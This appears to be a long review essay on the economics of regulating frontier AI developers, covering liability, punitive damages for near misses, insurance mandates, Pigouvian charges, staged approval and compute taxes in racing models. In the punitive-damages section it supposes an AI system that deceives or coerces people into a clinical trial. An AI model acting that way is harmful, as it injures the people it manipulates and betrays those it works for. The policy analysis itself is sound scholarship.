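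However, the court must know what due care consists of. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that plaintiffs would struggle to name a precaution that would have prevented their injury when nobody knows how to build reliably safe systems. Courts also ask narrow questions in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk, so Weil doubts that a court would ask whether a lab should have deployed its system at all.

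Whether real labs are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that, while several AI start-ups probably could not. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any AI company could pay.

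Capping a firm's loss at its current assets can understate what it has at stake, because bankruptcy also costs its owners future profits. Trout describes a model in which the prospect of losing those profits makes firms more careful if they mainly fear bankruptcy from an accident, but less careful if they mainly fear bankruptcy from poor profits. A start-up that loses money every year to keep up with its rivals may well have more reason to fear poor profits than an accident.

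### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for a possible catastrophe after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. They would be strictly liable for the accident and would also owe punitive damages, which are damages beyond the harm the plaintiff suffered.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. That $2 billion would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million as well as the $100,000.

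In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that would be too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from that conduct. *E*ₚ is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's expected injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

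The last ratio raises punitive damages for the kinds of accident where precautions most reduce the catastrophic risk. Suppose half of a system's compensable harm comes from deceiving people and half from arithmetic mistakes. Precautions that reduce the harm from deception reduce the catastrophic risk by the same proportion, while precautions against arithmetic mistakes don't affect it. The elasticities are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5, so victims of deception receive twice the punitive damages that their share of the harm alone would give them, and victims of arithmetic mistakes receive none.

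In the numerical race, suppose that a firm can pay nothing after a disaster, but that near misses are ten times as likely as disasters. Extra damages of 400/10 = 40 per near miss then give the firm the same expected bill as full liability, so its precaution rises from 0.04 to 0.68. This leaves only the prize motive uncorrected, and raising the extra damages to 52.5 per near miss would correct that too.

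A firm with 100 could pay 40 for a near miss, though it couldn't pay 400 for a disaster. But if near misses were only twice as likely as disasters, the firm would have to pay 200 for each one. It could pay only half of that, and its precaution would be 0.36. Charging this firm for near misses works fully only if they are at least four times as likely as disasters.

### The incentive to suppress near misses

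The calculation also assumes that precautions prevent the same proportion of near misses as of disasters. Suppose a firm can buy a cheap filter that stops half the near misses but no disasters. If the extra damages stay at 40, the filter halves the firm's expected bill, and its precaution against disasters falls to 0.36. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk, and responds that the formula should give heavy weight to the elasticity.

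The formula also prevents the firm from using the filter to reduce its expected punitive damages. When the filter halves the expected number of near misses, it also halves *C*ₜ, so the damages for each remaining near miss double to 80 and the expected total stays the same.

This safeguard works only if *C*ₜ is the harm the developer should have expected at deployment. Weil defines it that way but then suggests that juries could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done. If the formula uses actual harm, the punitive awards total *N* if there is a near miss and zero if there is not, so a firm that halves its chance of a near miss also halves its expected bill.

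In the clinical trial example, if the developer had expected only a 10% chance of any such accident, punitive damages of $2 billion would give an expected payment of $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm from the catastrophe. The damages would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal that harm.

Even with the right *C*ₜ, a firm that suppressed enough near misses could push the damages for each one beyond its ability to pay. In the numerical race, a firm with 100 cannot pay the damages for a near miss once there are fewer than four near misses for every disaster. Weil concedes that the proposal does badly if near misses are unlikely. It can work without many actual lawsuits, because firms change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay, but they will expect this only if near misses are reasonably likely.

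### What courts would have to decide

Existing American doctrine requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensatory damages. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change the doctrine on their own. State legislatures could remove the malice requirement, but a constitutional due process objection might remain.

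Strict liability would be a smaller change, because courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities. An essay in Noema compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. But Weil expects courts to refuse to put software development in that category unless new legislation is passed or judges change how they see AI risk.

Trout's December 2025 study notes that legislators in several states had moved to write catastrophic AI risks into law, and cites measures in New York and California. Recognising such a risk in a statute does not by itself increase the amount of money claimants can collect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes reducing liability, by protecting developers that volunteer for private certification from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The certifier's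 standards would then have to replace the incentive that those damages had provided.

A jury applying Weil's formula would also have to estimate *N*. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and warns that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk requires at least an implicit estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Weil also accepts inaccurate jury estimates, as long as the errors aren't biased in one direction.

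That last defence fails when the correct award is close to the most a firm can pay. Suppose the correct award is 80, and a jury is equally likely to award 20 or 140. The average award is correct, but a firm that can pay at most 100 pays either 20 or 100, an average of 60. The firm therefore has too little incentive to take care, even though the jury's errors are unbiased.

Weil argues that causation is easier to prove for AI than for climate change, because a particular system usually does the harm. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, the victim could sue all three. It is much harder to hold a company liable for harm it contributes to by intensifying the race. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes harm. OpenAI might be liable, but Weil thinks it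 implausible to hold Meta liable, even though its release added to the pressure on OpenAI.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that even if strict liability reduced risk, it could leave potential victims worse off, because it could raise the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety was worth.

### Making the other firms pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier AI firms would together pay whatever damages the responsible firm could not. The proposal is based on the state guaranty funds through which American insurers cover for an insolvent member. Friedman argues that the industry would then bear more of the risk it creates, and that firms would have a reason to monitor one another.

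Sharing liability does not by itself make a firm more careful about its own systems. Suppose each firm in the numerical race has 100. A firm that causes a disaster loses its 100 with or without the shared scheme. Under the scheme its rival must also pay 100, but a firm's own precaution has no effect on what it might owe for its rival's disasters. Both firms therefore still choose a precaution level of 0.20, and the chance of disaster stays at 16.8%, although victims collect twice as much.

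The scheme does change what the firms would agree on. Suppose all damages go to outsiders. Without the scheme, a disaster costs the two firms 300 in direct losses and 100 in damages, and a binding agreement would set precaution at 0.64. With the scheme, a disaster costs them 500 in total, and they would agree on 0.80. A firm could then gain 9.0 by secretly returning to 0.20, compared with 4.8 under the 0.64 agreement, so good monitoring would matter more.

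Friedman expects firms to negotiate safety practices, arrange outside audits and share tools for making AI systems safer. The proposal also allows for an explicit antitrust exemption. That could matter because consumers have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

Some of the terms could affect how careful a firm is. Each firm's share of the bill would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman suggests approximating with compute, the number of parameters in its models and revenue from AI. These measure the size of a firm's operations more than its care. A lab could lower its share by training smaller models, but not by testing the same model more thoroughly. Including audited safety practices in the formula would reward care more directly. The formula would have no effect in a race between two firms, because the only other firm would always owe the whole remainder.

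The point at which the others start paying also matters. Friedman thinks the cleanest rule is that the responsible firm must first exhaust its own ability to pay, but worries that bankruptcy could destroy a firm on the verge of a safety breakthrough. In the numerical race, precaution would fall from 0.20 to 0.12 if the rival started paying damages after the first 50.

To counter this, Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as a loan that the responsible firm must repay over time. Repayment would also help under the exhaustion rule, because it would draw on future profits. A firm that expected to lose its 100 and later repay 50 more would choose 0.28. For a firm's own accidents, the repayment requirement would have a larger effect than the sharing.

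The scheme also depends on the other firms having money left after a disaster, so no one could pay if a catastrophe ruined the whole industry. In the numerical race, the rival has to pay just after losing 150.

### Compulsory insurance

Firms that cannot pay full damages have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the injurer would not otherwise bear.

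With compulsory insurance, the firm pays for the harm in advance through its premiums. Suppose each firm in the numerical race must insure against the full harm of 400, and the insurer can see the firm's precautions and price them correctly. Each unit of precaution then lowers the premium by 32, and the firm chooses a precaution level of 0.68, the same as if it could pay full damages itself. The premium is 18.2, which a firm with assets of 100 can afford.

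If the insurer can't see the firm's precautions, the premium doesn't depend on them, and the firm pays nothing extra after a disaster. The firm would then choose 0.04, so compulsory insurance would make it less careful than it would be under a cap of 100. Insurance improves on that cap only if premiums reflect more than a quarter of the true effect of precaution.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares compulsory insurance with requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets. An asset requirement does not weaken the incentive to take care, but it keeps out some firms whose activity would do more good than harm. Under Weil's version of compulsory insurance, the required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and a developer could hold enough capital instead of buying a policy. An insurer might estimate the risk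 more cautiously than an optimistic developer would.

Firms paying accurate premiums would still be motivated by the prize, as firms were in the numerical race under uncapped liability. Trout's 2025 study nevertheless finds that insurers could help provide a minimum level of safety because, besides setting premiums, they can inspect a firm, refuse to cover it, enforce safety codes and pay for research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates vehicles in crash tests, though Trout says such cooperation between insurers is unusual.

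For AI, Trout recommends an insurance mandate that covers catastrophic risks and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the firm they cover. An insurer that covers all the main competitors has no stake in which of them wins. If the two firms in the numerical race owned a mutual that covered all harm to outsiders and could make precaution a condition of cover, it would be in their joint interest to require precaution of 0.88. This would have the same effect as combining an agreement with liability for outside harm. Trout does not expect insurers to achieve full efficiency in practice.

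Existing policies fall far short of this. Trout reports that they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that limits on each claim leave the economy largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers have begun selling products specifically for AI liability, but warns that insurance could encourage carelessness unless liability depends on verified safeguards.

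Like the firm, a private insurer could not pay for harms well above $20 billion. Trout (2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of disasters that no insurer could cover. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. The fee would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, because the state would collect it before any disaster occurred.

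## A Pigouvian charge when developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A state that collects a charge before any disaster must estimate the harm, and experts disagree about that estimate. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could warn openly about AI, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has dismissed such warnings as overblown. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) cite both men and ask whether a Pigouvian charge still works when the developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. The paper first appeared in 2023, and its conclusion has changed since.

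### One developer and a limited release

The model has two periods and a single developer with a finished system. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or run a beta test with a limited number of users. In the second, it either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Each user pays what the system is worth to them, but also adds to a harm that falls on the whole population, such as fraud or political polarisation. This harm is proportional to the number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, though each extra tester raises that likelihood by less than the one before.

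Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer expects no more harm than society does, and that neither changes its mind on hearing the other's opinion. They measure welfare by society's beliefs, so the developer's optimism counts as a mistake in their model.

### Charging for actual or expected harm

A regulator can charge the developer for the harm that actually occurs, which works like full strict liability, or for the harm that the regulator expects. If everyone holds the same beliefs, charging for actual harm leads to efficient choices in both periods. Suppose instead that a full release is worth 20 per period, and that society expects it to do 30 of harm while the developer expects 5. Under a charge on actual harm, the developer releases the system because it expects to gain 15 after paying the charge. Under a charge on the harm the regulator expects, it would pay 30 to earn 20,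 so it doesn't release the system.

The second charge works badly for testing. Suppose the system is either harmless or causes harm of 50 per period when everyone uses it. Society's estimate of 30 then means a 60% chance that the system is harmful, and the developer's estimate of 5 means a 10% chance. Suppose also that a test on a share *m* of the population reveals whether the system is harmful with probability √*m*, and that the regulator updates the charge afterwards.

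By society's estimate, the test does 30*m* of harm and is worth 20*m* to the testers, a net cost of 10*m*. In return, there is a 40% chance that the system is harmless, in which case a successful test makes a release worth 20 possible in the second period. Society therefore wants the test size that maximises

8√*m* − 10*m*,

which is 16% of the population. The developer also faces a cost of 10*m*, because it pays 30*m* and earns 20*m*. But it is 90% sure that the system is harmless, so it maximises 18√*m* − 10*m* and tests on 81% of the population. Its optimism no longer affects what it expects to pay, but it still affects what it expects to learn.

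| Policy | Share of population with access in the first period | Expected welfare over both periods, by society's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 100% | −20 |
| Charge on actual harm | 100% | −2.0 |
| Charge on expected harm | 81% | −0.9 |
| Test limited to 16%, then approval or withdrawal | 16% | 1.6 |

A test this large is, by society's estimate, worse than abandoning the system. The charge on actual harm does this well only because no doubt remains after the first period in this example. In the model, some doubt remains after a test, so an optimistic developer facing that charge also releases too often in the second period.

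A regulator that knew the developer's belief could correct how much it tests with a first-period surcharge of 12.5 on top of the 30. But a developer that shared society's belief would respond to the same surcharge by testing on only about 3% of the population. Asking developers what they believe wouldn't help, since every developer would claim to be pessimistic to pay less. If the regulator has to charge all developers the same rate per user, it can only choose a compromise. If the charge could never exceed the revenue from sales, testing would cost this developer nothing, so it would test on everyone.

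### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) introduced a limit on the number of users as a remedy, and kept it in 2026. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a test, and caps the size of the test. After seeing the results, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In the example, the cap is 16%. Any developer at least as optimistic as society wants to test on at least that many people, so all such developers test on exactly 16%, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

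The regulator still has to know what the system is worth to users, how much harm to expect, how likely a test of each size is to reveal that harm, and how many people are actually using the system. Governments may struggle with this. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023, revised 2024) cite a count in which industry alone had built 71 large AI models and governments had built two.

The cap does much worse than a charge on actual harm if the developer turns out to be right. If the true chance of harm is 10%, testing on 16% of the population and then deciding yields 9.6, while the charge would yield 33. Most such tests reveal nothing, and the regulator then withdraws a system that is probably harmless. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that such a charge performs well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides disagree little. They see the American reliance on liability as suited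 to that case, and the European Union's bans and supervised trials (regulatory sandboxes) as suited to strong disagreement.

In the 2023 version the approval rule was only second best, because the developer also chose how ambitious a system to build. A regulator's threat to reject anything too ambitious isn't credible, because once the developer has paid to build such a system, testing it and approving it if the results are good is better than banning it. The developer foresees this and, under fairly general conditions, builds something riskier than society would want. The later versions reach the optimum by assuming that the system already exists. That assumption leaves out most of what rivals in a race compete over, which is what to build and how soon.

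The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of users matters just as much. It suits fraud and misinformation, but a single user could be enough for a biological attack, so a test on 16% of the population would carry far more than 16% of the danger. The rule also comes too late for harm that arises in training, as some of it does in Gan's model. And if a release can't be undone, as when anyone can download the model, the results of a test can't inform a later decision. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that in this case the regulator should permit a release only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.

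Developers sometimes limit releases even when no rule requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

### Prices and quantities

A charge sets a price and lets the firm choose the quantity, while a cap or a safety floor sets the quantity. Economists usually compare the two with a rule that Martin Weitzman published in 1974 and restated in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019). When the regulator doesn't know the firm's costs, a price is better if the marginal benefit is flatter than the marginal cost, and a quantity is better if it is steeper. A price lets the firm adjust to its costs, but the quantity then varies, which is dangerous if a small shortfall does a lot of harm.

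Under the rule, a charge is better than a floor in the numerical race, because the marginal benefit of precaution is constant at 44 of prevented harm while the marginal cost rises. If each unit of precaution costs the firms 5 more or 5 less than the regulator thought, the efficient level is 0.78 or 0.98 instead of 0.88. The charge of 42 produces the efficient level in either case, while a floor at 0.88 loses 0.5 of welfare. Under the same rule, a charge would be the worse choice in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model if the hazard jumped as soon as a firm crossed the safety threshold, because a charge set slightly too low could then lead a firm to cross it.

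Charges fail in Guerreiro and colleagues' model because the developer acts on an optimistic opinion about risk that the regulator rejects, not because of these slopes. A cap is useful there because it keeps that opinion from affecting the outcome. In Weitzman's model, the firm knows something about its costs, and a price is useful because it lets the firm act on that knowledge. The case for a cap is therefore weaker the more a developer's optimism comes from knowing its own system better than the regulator does.

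### What rivals add to the charge

The model has no rivals, so the developer has no prize motive. Suppose that releasing early to the whole population would also let the developer take customers worth 5 from a competitor. Under a charge equal to expected harm, a developer that shares society's beliefs now loses 5*m* on a test instead of 10*m*, so it tests on 64% of the population instead of 16%. The charge would have to rise from 30 to 35 to keep the test at 16%, while a cap of 16% would not have to change.

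In the numerical race, the efficient charge of 42 likewise consists of 32 for harm to others and 10 for the prize motive. Disagreement adds a third component. If firms think precaution is half as effective as it really is, they count their own loss as 6 per unit instead of 12, and the efficient charge rises to 32 + 10 + 6 = 48. If they think precaution has no effect, the charge rises to 54.

In this race, a regulator that didn't know which of these beliefs the firms held could still set a charge in advance that was nearly right for all of them. At a charge of 48, precaution would be 0.76 if the firms thought it useless and 1 if they agreed with the regulator. Either level would put welfare about 0.7 below its maximum of 28.7. Liability would not come close for every belief, since under damages of 400 the same beliefs would produce precaution anywhere from 0 to 0.68.

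Misjudging the prize reduces welfare more. If the regulator believed that *k* was 0.1 and kept the charge at 42, but *k* was actually 0.3, precaution would fall to 0.48 and welfare would fall by 8.

Optimism also helps a firm win. Suppose one firm thinks precaution is half as effective as it is and the other judges it correctly. Under damages of 400, they choose precaution levels of 0.24 and 0.68 respectively, which gives the optimist a 54.4% chance of the prize. Under the charge of 42, its chance is only 51.2%.

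### Putting a value on catastrophe

To set a charge on expected harm, a regulator has to assign a monetary value to disaster. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million per life that American agencies use when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. This can reasonably exceed one year's income because it protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the risk might materialise, the $100,000 comes to between 5% and 10% of income a year.

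For roughly 340 million Americans, avoiding each percentage point of extinction risk is then worth $34 trillion. A developer would owe $3.4 billion for a training run that added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The full figure would be higher, because this one excludes people outside the United States and future generations. Nobody can measure a risk that small, and the charge is proportional to the estimate. Jones's baseline is a risk of 1%, well below AI researchers' median estimates of 5% to 10%. If estimates for a single training run varied as much, the highest charge would be five to ten times the lowest.

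Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk, and the answer is less sensitive to the size of the risk. In the baseline, the risk arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year, compared with 8.3% if the risk is half as large and 23.2% if it is twice as large. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

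These percentages are not tax rates. If safety research didn't work, the best amount to spend on it would be zero, but a dangerous training run would still impose the same expected harm, and its developer should still pay the same charge. A charge can also succeed while raising little money, as the charge of 42 does in the numerical race.

Jones closes by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, says Jones's minimum for such spending is 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. A GPU tax doesn't depend on how dangerous a particular system is, so governments can collect it even if nobody agrees on the danger. This also makes it a crude Pigouvian charge, since the tax is the same on a chip used for safety tests as on one used for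 a reckless training run.

A tax could instead fall more heavily on systems that fail a public safety standard. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses this design and warns that firms might learn to pass the test without reducing the underlying risk much.

### A voluntary tax on cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a charge meant to work without a government's power to tax. It builds on Tan's model, in which two rivals deploy at an expected loss because each fears that the other will go first. A "matchmaker" would find labs whose data, computing power or research complement one another, arrange for them to share, and check that they keep to the terms. Each deal makes both labs' projects more valuable and so brings deployment closer. The matchmaker would charge for the harm from that speed-up and spend the money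 on alignment research.

The fee for a deal is

*r* = *λ*e^(−*λτ*) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/*μ*.

Here *D* is the loss from a disaster, *τ* is the time spent on safety research and *λ* is the speed of learning, so the first factor is how much a little more time would raise the chance of an aligned system. A deal multiplies the combined value of the two projects by *k*, and *μ* is the rate at which that value grows without a deal. The last factor is meant to be the time the deal saves, but for two equal labs it is twice the true saving because it adds the two labs' gains. The doubling happens to give the right fee if each lab loses *D* in a disaster and nobody else loses anything. If outsiders would lose 250 and each lab 100, the fee should be 2.25 times as high.

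Labs will pay only if the fee is less than they gain from the deal, and less than it would cost them to arrange the deal themselves. Kapelko expects large labs to meet both conditions easily. For two equal labs with projects worth *V* each, however, the first condition reduces to

*V* > *λ*(1 − *π*)*D*/*μ*,

where *π* is the chance that the system is aligned. The size of the deal cancels out, and a greater danger makes the condition harder to meet. With *D* = 100 and *π* = 0.8, as in the earlier example of Tan's race, and with *λ* equal to *μ*, each project must be worth more than 20. But when the winner takes everything, the rivals in that example deploy as soon as *V* reaches 12.5, so they would never have paid the fee. Refusing does prevent a deal that would have done more harm than good. It also leaves the matchmaker with no revenue and the race as it was.

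However many deals a matchmaker arranged, it would tax only the acceleration that came from them. A lab that raced alone would pay nothing and would have just as much reason to race for the prize. The benefit therefore has to come from funding safety research. Kapelko proves that a steady flow of funding eventually closes the range of values in which rivals deploy at a loss, provided that the follower gets some share of the prize. With no share, the range never closes. With an investment cost of 10, the chance of alignment must reach 96.7% to close the range if the follower's share is 20%, and 99.9% if it is 1%. When little safety research is under way at the start, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait for the range to close by only about 29%, and the rivals may deploy in the meantime.

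The research might also speed up the race. If capability spillover exceeds a critical level, safety cannot catch up in time, however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the calculation, any spillover makes a very large number of deals counterproductive. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with models' general capabilities.

Setting the fee also requires estimates of *D* and of the speed of safety learning, for which Kapelko concedes there is no accepted measure. Under the proposal, participants would set the fee by vote and could delegate their votes to experts. The labs that pay the fee would therefore help choose the estimate of harm used to set it. They would benefit from a low estimate and, if Guerreiro and colleagues are right about developers, would also sincerely believe that a low estimate is correct.

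## Taxing or capping compute when safety work also needs it

In the numerical race, a charge of 42 for each unit of precaution left out brings both firms to the efficient level of precaution. No tax office can measure missing precaution, so a real charge would probably fall on compute, which safety research also uses. Suppose each unit of speed uses one unit of compute, and the precaution it displaces would have used half a unit. A firm that becomes more careful then saves tax on only half a unit, so the tax must be 84 to match the effect of the charge. At the efficient level, each firm would pay 47 in tax and lose 25 overall, so both would quit unless the state refunded more than half of the tax. If safety work needs as much compute as the speed it replaces, no tax rate changes precaution.

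Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that split their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows AGI's arrival. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of it from safety to speed. Each firm expects to gain from AGI up to a critical number of firms, beyond which they still race but at an expected loss. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms exceeds that critical number.

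### Why more firms means more speed

A stripped-down race with invented numbers shows how these results can arise. Its equations are not Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' own.

Suppose *n* firms split a pool of compute equally, and each uses a share *a* of its compute for speed and the rest for safety. AGI arrives at a random time, after 2/*a* years on average. The winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability *a*, so only the winner's safety affects the risk. The winner earns *V* = 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses *D* = 50 if there is one. Firms discount the future at 5% a year.

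Call the present value of the race to a firm *U*. A firm that reaches AGI expects (1 − *a*)*V* − *aD*, but the race is then over, so it gives up *U*. Its chance of getting there at any moment is proportional to *a*, so it chooses the *a* that maximises

*a*[(1 − *a*)*V* − *aD* − *U*],

which is

*a* = (*V* − *U*)/[2(*V* + *D*)].

A firm with good prospects can afford to be careful, because it loses less by letting the race go on. More firms make those prospects worse. When somebody reaches AGI, each firm's expected payoff, before it knows who won, is

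(1 − *a*)*V*/*n* − *aD*.

A larger *n* cuts each firm's chance of the prize but not its loss from a catastrophe. *U* falls and *a* rises:

| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 11.3 years | 73.5 |
| 2 | 28% | 7.2 years | 22.1 |
| 3 | 32% | 6.3 years | 7.0 |
| 4 | 33% | 6.0 years | 0 |
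| 6 | 35% | 5.7 years | −6.7 |
| 8 | 36% | 5.6 years | −10.0 |

### The critical number

The payoff reaches zero at four firms. At that point *U* is also zero, so *a* = *V*/[2(*V* + *D*)], and putting this into the expected payoff gives

*n* = 2 + *V*/*D*.

A worse catastrophe (a larger *D*) lowers the critical number, but the number always stays above two because firms also become more careful. In Tan's model, two rivals can deploy at a loss because they cannot choose their safety level.

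In the example, eight firms keep racing even though each expects to lose 10. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors, explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Staying in the race is worth −7.8 today, while quitting when the other seven carry on is worth −13.6. All eight would prefer that nobody raced.

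Ethan Bueno de Mesquita concludes from this that executives who call for industry-wide rules while spending billions on the race may be acting out of self-interest, since such rules would relieve their own firms of pressure to sacrifice safety.

### When a cap lowers the risk

More compute for every firm brings AGI closer, so firms discount its consequences less. This makes *U* larger if they expect to gain, and they shift resources to safety, but more negative if they expect to lose, and they shift resources to speed. At the critical number, *U* is zero, so the split between safety and speed stays the same.

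A cap that halves every firm's compute does the reverse. So does a tax that doubles the price of compute, if firms have fixed budgets. These are the resulting chances of catastrophe:

| Firms | Compute halved | Compute unchanged | Compute doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 17.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.4% | 35.9% | 36.3% |

A cap therefore lowers the risk in a crowded race but raises it in a concentrated one. With two or more firms, it changes the risk by little more than a percentage point while roughly doubling the wait for AGI, from 7.2 years to 13.7 with two firms. The table shows the risk once AGI arrives, which leaves out any benefit from the delay. In Gan's three-lab race, safety knowledge builds up over time, so an extra six years could matter far more than the change in how firms split their compute.

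Racing firms might use up some of that benefit. In this example, if a discovery halved the danger of any given split of compute between safety and speed, firms would devote more compute to speed and end up with the same risk as if their compute had doubled. That risk would be slightly lower than before in a race between two firms and slightly higher in a race among eight.

The reversal at four firms also relies on the assumption that danger depends on the *share* of compute spent on speed. If danger depended only on the total amount of safety work, extra compute would lower the risk and a cap would raise it, whatever the number of firms, as long as winning was worth having.

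Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make this relationship explicit, and they let firms choose how much compute to buy. A firm that uses *X*ₚ of compute for performance and *X*ₛ for safety achieves

performance *p* = *BX*ₚ^*β* and safety *s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*),

where *s* is the odds that it avoids a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, *α* and *β* measure how well each scales with compute, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Multiplying both uses of compute by *c* multiplies *s* by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Jensen and colleagues' numerical solutions show that, for two identical firms, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely exactly when *θ* > *α*/*β*.

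If *α* = *β* = 0.5 and a tax makes a firm halve its compute for both uses, a 75% chance of avoiding a disaster (odds of 3 to 1) rises to 81% when *θ* = 2 and falls to 72% when *θ* = 0.5. In the example with up to eight firms, only the ratio of speed to safety matters. That puts it on the boundary between these cases, which is why the cap has such a small effect on the risk.

There is little evidence on which case is real. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size, but this is weak evidence about whether safety work can keep up with systems that do AI research themselves.

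Exempting safety compute from the tax or cap would solve this problem if inspectors could identify which compute is used for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites work showing that cloud providers can distinguish compute used for training from compute used to serve customers. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, and genuine safety research can also advance capability. A lab facing a steep tax would have a strong incentive to label capability research as safety research.

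### Merging firms

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. In the example, merging eight firms into two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 36% to 28%, a much larger effect than any of the caps has with two or more firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capability. The order matters because doubling the compute of the two merged firms lowers the risk further, to 27%, whereas doubling it for all eight would have raised it slightly.

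The result also depends on what happens to the absorbed firms' compute. If six of the eight firms closed and nobody used their chips, the risk would fall only to 31%, though the average wait would grow to 26 years. A tax steep enough to drive out weaker labs would have a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues' model cannot capture this because no firm in it enters or leaves.

The fixed pool of compute also doesn't explain why having many firms is dangerous. If the number of firms grew from two to eight and each newcomer brought as much compute as an incumbent had, the risk would reach 37%, and AGI would arrive in 1.4 years on average. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no single winner and no fixed pool, and find that two competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would.

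The example leaves out customers who pay monopoly prices and a government that must regulate the surviving firm. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that a monopoly at any layer of the AI industry could weaken the US government's power to protect national security if one provider became too big to fail. It also accepts that a decentralised market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety. A merger that makes the race safer could therefore make later rules harder to enforce, including rules on the merged firm's safety work.

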